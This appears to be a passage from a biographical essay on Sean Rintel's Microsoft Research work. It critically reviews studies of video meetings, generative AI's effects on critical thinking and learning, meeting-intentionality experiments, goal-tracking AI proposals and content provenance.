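Two claims recur in this work: that a tool should fit the social practices of a meeting, and that realism matters less than people expect. Rintel combines them on his website when he says that the value of collaboration technology lies in its "adaptability to purpose, not its fidelity to reality". The second claim goes back to at least 1992, when Jim Hollan and Scott Stornetta argued that designers should stop trying to imitate being there and look for things that people can't do in person.

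Some of Rintel's own results fit poorly with both claims. In a 2024 study, he and others built a virtual meeting room that turned each person's webcam picture into 3D video and seated everyone in the same space. People could tell who was looking at whom more easily than in the ordinary grid, which should suit the way they take turns. But participants found the grid more comfortable and professional, and 26 of the 48 preferred it.

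Rintel explains that designers have to work with people's familiarity with existing tools. He may well be right, since by 2024 office workers had spent four years using video grids. But this explanation makes the first claim very hard to refute. The claim could have explained a preference for the virtual room by people's habit of following each other's eyes, and it can explain a preference for the grid by their habit of using grids. It is good advice about what to study before building anything, but predicting which design people will prefer would require saying beforehand which practices matter most.

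The second claim has a plainer counterexample. In a 2023 experiment with 75 people, Rintel and others used spatial audio, which makes each voice seem to come from a different place. Conversations felt more interactive and more like sharing a room, so the more realistic meeting was better. The webcam avatars are a similar case, because their movements were more lifelike than those of the other two.

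A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence better. People seem to benefit from the cues they use to manage a conversation, such as where a voice comes from or whether someone is nodding, but they seem to gain much less from a lifelike face. Even this may not hold for everyone, because many of the participants worked for a technology company and were probably more used to video meetings and more patient with prototypes than, say, the staff of a school. Rintel's employer also sells meeting software, although the finding that people send email during almost a third of their meetings does not help to sell it.

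### The New Future of Work reports

Microsoft also collects research on work, both its own and other people's, in a series called the New Future of Work reports. Rintel reproduces a note in which Jaime Teevan, the company's chief scientist, describes the series. The first report, in January 2021, covered working without a shared office, and the second, in 2022, covered the return to offices and hybrid work. The 2023 report was about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the 2024 report was about what happened when organisations began using them in earnest. Teevan edited the fifth report, which came out in December 2025.

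Rintel is a co-author of all five reports, but the first has 24 authors and the later ones have more. In the 2023 and 2025 reports, his name and Sellen's are in a small group before the long alphabetical list, which suggests that he had a larger part in those two.

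## How did he turn to generative AI, and what is his role now?

Rintel came to generative AI largely through research on meetings. His group at Microsoft Research thought that many meetings go badly because nobody has said what they are for, and that a chatbot could be used to prompt people to say so. They called the project Intentional Meetings. By November 2024, Microsoft's page for it also listed papers on AI in data analysis, education and office work in general.

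On his website, Rintel describes the turn as a shift from studying how people collaborate, the subject of much of his earlier research, to asking why they do. He thinks that as AI produces more of the work, what matters most is whether technology helps people understand their purpose.

### Tools for Thought

Until sometime in the first half of 2026, Rintel also co-led Tools for Thought, a Microsoft Research project on how AI could help people think. Most AI tools finish a task for someone, such as drafting a report. Microsoft Research warns in its project summary that this may change how people think, and so how they learn, build skills and use their expertise. People who write a report themselves usually find out which parts they don't understand, but they may not if AI writes it for them.

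Two of his main collaborators on this work are Lev Tankelevitch and Advait Sarkar, both researchers at the Cambridge lab. Tankelevitch led the project's paper on metacognition and its field experiment on meetings. Microsoft's *Intentional Meetings* page listed him as a Senior Researcher in November 2024. Sarkar had led the 2021 study of typed chat in video meetings. In a 2023 paper of his own, Sarkar argued that AI moves office work from producing material to "critical integration", in which people decide what they want, choose among the AI's outputs and judge the result.

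### Thinking about your own thinking

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024), Tankelevitch, Rintel, Sarkar, Sellen and three others argued that using generative AI requires a lot of metacognition, which is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, for example by judging how sure one is of an answer. The paper won a Best Paper award at CHI, one of the main HCI conferences.

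Suppose a manager wants a memo about a budget cut. She has to decide whether to use AI. If she does, she has to know what the memo should achieve and break the job into parts she can ask for. Then she has to judge the draft, and also whether she knows enough about the subject to judge it. If she wrote the memo herself, she might notice by the second paragraph that she hadn't decided whether she was announcing the cut or asking for opinions, but a chatbot will produce a fluent memo even if she hasn't decided.

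They proposed two remedies. AI tools could support metacognition by prompting people to plan and evaluate their work. The tools could also require less of it by being easier to understand and adjust. These remedies can conflict, because a prompt to plan gives people one more thing to deal with.

Rintel also worked with Auste Simkute and others on a review of studies of people using generative AI. They started from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the ways in which automating a job can make the part left to people harder. They argued that generative AI can lower productivity because people end up checking text they didn't write, and because its suggestions interrupt them.

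Ian Drosos invented Promptions with Rintel, Sarkar and three others to make AI easier to adjust. When someone types a request, the software generates buttons and checkboxes suited to it, so they can change the answer without rewriting the prompt. In a test with 16 people, participants preferred these to a fixed set of controls, although they found it hard to predict how each control would change the answer. Microsoft has released the code for anyone to use.

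### What can the survey show?

Rintel's most widely read work on AI is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), for which Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch, Rintel and three others surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. According to Rintel, it is the most downloaded CHI paper in the ACM Digital Library, with over 161,000 downloads.

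People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. They said AI saved them effort in finding information, solving problems and drafting, but it also took effort to verify its answers, fit them into their work and steer the AI.

These results do not establish that AI makes people worse at thinking. The survey asked people to recall their own effort and did not test their ability. It is also unclear whether confidence in the AI leads people to think less, or whether people who don't want to think hard about a task are more willing to trust it. Less effort is sometimes sensible, for example when writing an email to reschedule lunch.

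Lee and colleagues state part of this limit in their subtitle, which refers to "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort". A year later, Rintel, Sarkar and Tankelevitch returned to the problem in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch et al., 2026). They point out that what people report about working with AI often differs from what researchers measure. In one study they cite, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kewenig and colleagues recommend that studies of AI's effect on thinking include objective measures, which the survey lacked.

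They also cite evidence against assuming a general decline. A study at a large American university found that ChatGPT's arrival had no significant effect on grades. They add that research on AI and learning uses such varied methods, and is so prone to publication bias (journals' preference for striking results), that it is too early for an overall verdict.

Like the pandemic diaries, the survey relied on people's own accounts. That is a reasonable start, because thinking is harder to record than a video call. On his website, Rintel heads his summary of the survey "GenAI makes thinking feel easier", which is about as much as the survey can support. His broader claim there, that AI's speed and fluency can erode critical thinking, needs other evidence.

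### Notes or a chatbot?

In one experiment, Pia Kreijkes, Rintel and ten others worked with 405 students aged 14 and 15 in schools in England. The students studied two passages using a large language model, taking notes, or doing both. Three days later they took tests of how well they understood and remembered the passages.

Students did better after taking notes, with or without the AI, than after using the AI alone. But most of them preferred the AI and thought it had helped them more. Rintel and his co-authors report that many students valued the AI for making difficult material easier to follow, and notes for keeping them engaged and helping them remember.

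This is much better evidence than the survey because the researchers assigned the methods at random, registered their plan in advance and tested what the students had learned. The study also shows why asking people which tool helps them can mislead. But it compared the AI with note-taking, an established way of studying, so it doesn't show that students learned less with the AI than they would have by just reading. The tests also came three days later, which is too soon to tell whether months of using AI would weaken anyone's ability to read a difficult text. The fairly mild practical advice is that students who use a chatbot should take notes as well.

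### Knowing what a meeting is for

Rintel applies the same concern to groups in his research on meetings. He and his colleagues use the term "meeting intentionality" to mean being explicit about why a meeting is held and using that purpose to plan and run it.

They began by studying how organisers and participants think about meeting goals, in a 2024 paper led by Ava Scott. They found that different understandings of a meeting's purpose could cause tension over how to prepare and take part. They then ran small studies of prototypes. In one, employees who talked through their upcoming meetings with an AI coach said that putting goals into words helped them focus, and some went on to share agendas or rethink recurring meetings. In another, 15 employees replayed recordings of their own meetings with two AI tools. One quietly displayed the topics and goals, which helped people notice when the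 discussion had drifted. The other showed pop-up questions, which prompted people to act but could also interrupt them.

Tankelevitch, Rintel and three others then ran a much larger test, which they published in 2026. It covered 361 employees of a global technology company and 7,196 real meetings over two weeks. Employees in one group answered a few questions about their goals before each meeting. Everyone, including the control group, rated each meeting afterwards. Answering the questions had no statistically significant effect on the meetings' perceived effectiveness.

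Both groups reported that they had become more aware of meeting goals and better at communicating them. The researchers concluded that the ratings had accidentally worked as a treatment. Having to rate every meeting probably makes people think about the purpose of the next one.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because no group went without the ratings. Employees who knew they were in a study of meetings may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A company could fairly conclude that asking about goals before every meeting adds little if it already asks for ratings afterwards. Testing whether either practice is better than nothing would require a third group that was asked for neither.

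### Purpose before output

On his website, Rintel sets out principles for designing AI tools. He wants the software to ask people why they want something before it generates anything, because working out the purpose is valuable in itself. Otherwise, he writes, "speed without purpose just produces faster noise". He would ask whether an AI tool helped someone think more clearly about why they were doing the work.

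Kewenig and colleagues tested a version of this. They asked 297 American workers to write two briefs with an AI chatbot, one about a four-day week for a city's employees and one about introducing hybrid work at a client's company. For the first brief, about half, chosen at random, used an interface that prompted them to state their message, who would read it and what the reader should do. It then helped them break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

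The people who had answered the questions wrote better briefs both times. An AI judge that saw plain text rated their briefs less than a tenth of a point higher on a four-point scale. Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs with their original formatting, rated them more than four tenths of a point higher. The gain on the second brief is encouraging because it suggests that people had learned something about giving instructions. Their prompts had also become clearer.

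They found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful. They also spent longer on the first brief, about 28 minutes compared with 16 for the others, although the researchers found that the extra time did not explain the difference in quality.

Three days later, the researchers asked the participants what they had written about. Of those who had used the ordinary chat window, 46% could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 65% of those who had answered the questions. Only about half of the participants replied, so the size of this gap is very uncertain. The participants had also been recruited online to write about an invented city, and an employee would probably remember a brief that her manager was waiting for.

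A more practical problem is that people will probably switch off a tool if they find it tiring and can't see that it improves their work. On the second brief, 40% of the participants pasted in much of the task description as their prompt, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. That included more than a third of those who had used the questions. Kewenig and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will switch the tool off, and suggest spreading the questions over the course of the writing instead of asking them all at the start.

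That would also ease a tension between two of Rintel's principles. He says that people often find out what they think by making rough versions of it, and he wants AI to make experiments easy to run and undo. But someone who discovers her purpose by drafting can't state it before the first draft. The two principles are compatible only if the stated purpose is a first guess that she can keep revising. For many small jobs, such as translating a sentence, she already knows the purpose, and a question about it would just get in the way.

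### Whose goals?

Rintel distinguishes between AI that helps people find words for what they already intend and AI that proposes goals for them. He worries that the second kind teaches people to accept goals they never chose.

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, who did not work with Rintel, tested this difference in *Optimized but Unowned* (2026). Their participants first reflected on their lives. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while others retyped, word for word, three goals that an AI had written from their reflections. Two weeks later, the people who had written their own goals were more likely to have acted on them. The AI's goals were just as relevant and better worded, but people felt less ownership of them. This supports Rintel's distinction, at least for personal goals, though the result may not extend to work, where managers often set people's goals.

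Rintel's own recent work goes some way towards letting AI suggest goals. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes that AI systems keep a lasting record of what each person is trying to achieve. Someone who asks for a summary of a report might be preparing for a meeting or writing a proposal, and would need a different summary for each. The record would link each task to the larger goals it serves and the steps it requires. People would enter some goals themselves, and the AI would infer others from documents, messages and meetings.

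They want the software to mark inferred goals as provisional until the person accepts or changes them, which keeps the proposal close to Rintel's principle. They also point out that goals are difficult to infer, because the software has to work out what someone wants to do next from evidence of what she has already done.

The more serious worry is surveillance, because a record of every employee's goals and progress would be very useful to a manager who wanted to monitor staff. Molinaro and colleagues recognise this and call for limits on who can see which goals, but they don't say who would set them. In most workplaces, the employer probably would.

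Rintel has a related concern about AI summaries of meetings. A summary looks neutral, but it puts some contributions first and drops others, and people may later hold each other to it. Speech recognition can also be less accurate for quiet voices and for accents that were rare in its training data, so the summary may leave out people who already tended to be overlooked in the meeting. He suggests letting participants edit the summary, or showing several summaries side by side.

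### His current post

Rintel works in Brisbane and reports to the Cambridge lab. His title is Senior Principal Research Manager, but his projects changed during 2026. In his December 2025 Microsoft profile, he wrote that he co-led Tools for Thought and led the work on Intentional Meetings. A Microsoft biography still listed him as co-leader of Tools for Thought in February 2026. By June, his profile placed him in the People-Centric AI team and listed both earlier roles as past. In the October version, he wrote that he had recently started work on Microsoft Research's Project Provenance.

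Rintel most likely still worked at Microsoft in November 2026. The paper by Molinaro and colleagues, from that month, lists all its authors under Microsoft or Microsoft Research, although an author can change jobs before a paper comes out. On his website that month, Rintel wrote that he worked in HCI, "most recently" at Microsoft Research. He had used the same words in May, when he still worked there, so they don't necessarily mean he had left.

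He is also a Partner Investigator in the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Quality Work in the Digital Age, which runs from 2026 to 2032.

Project Provenance deals with content provenance, information about where digital content came from and how it has been changed. For example, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record to a picture, and an AI company can hide a watermark in the images its software makes. Microsoft helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of companies that sets standards for such records.

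The project studies how people understand and use this information. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Provenance* page, this question is neglected, and better technology will help only if people can interpret the signals and act on them. The project's members include Sellen, Kewenig and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

The subject suits Rintel's experience with signals that people have to interpret for themselves, such as silence on a bad line. A missing provenance label may likewise mean that a picture is fake, that the camera was too old to attach a record, or that a website removed the record during upload.
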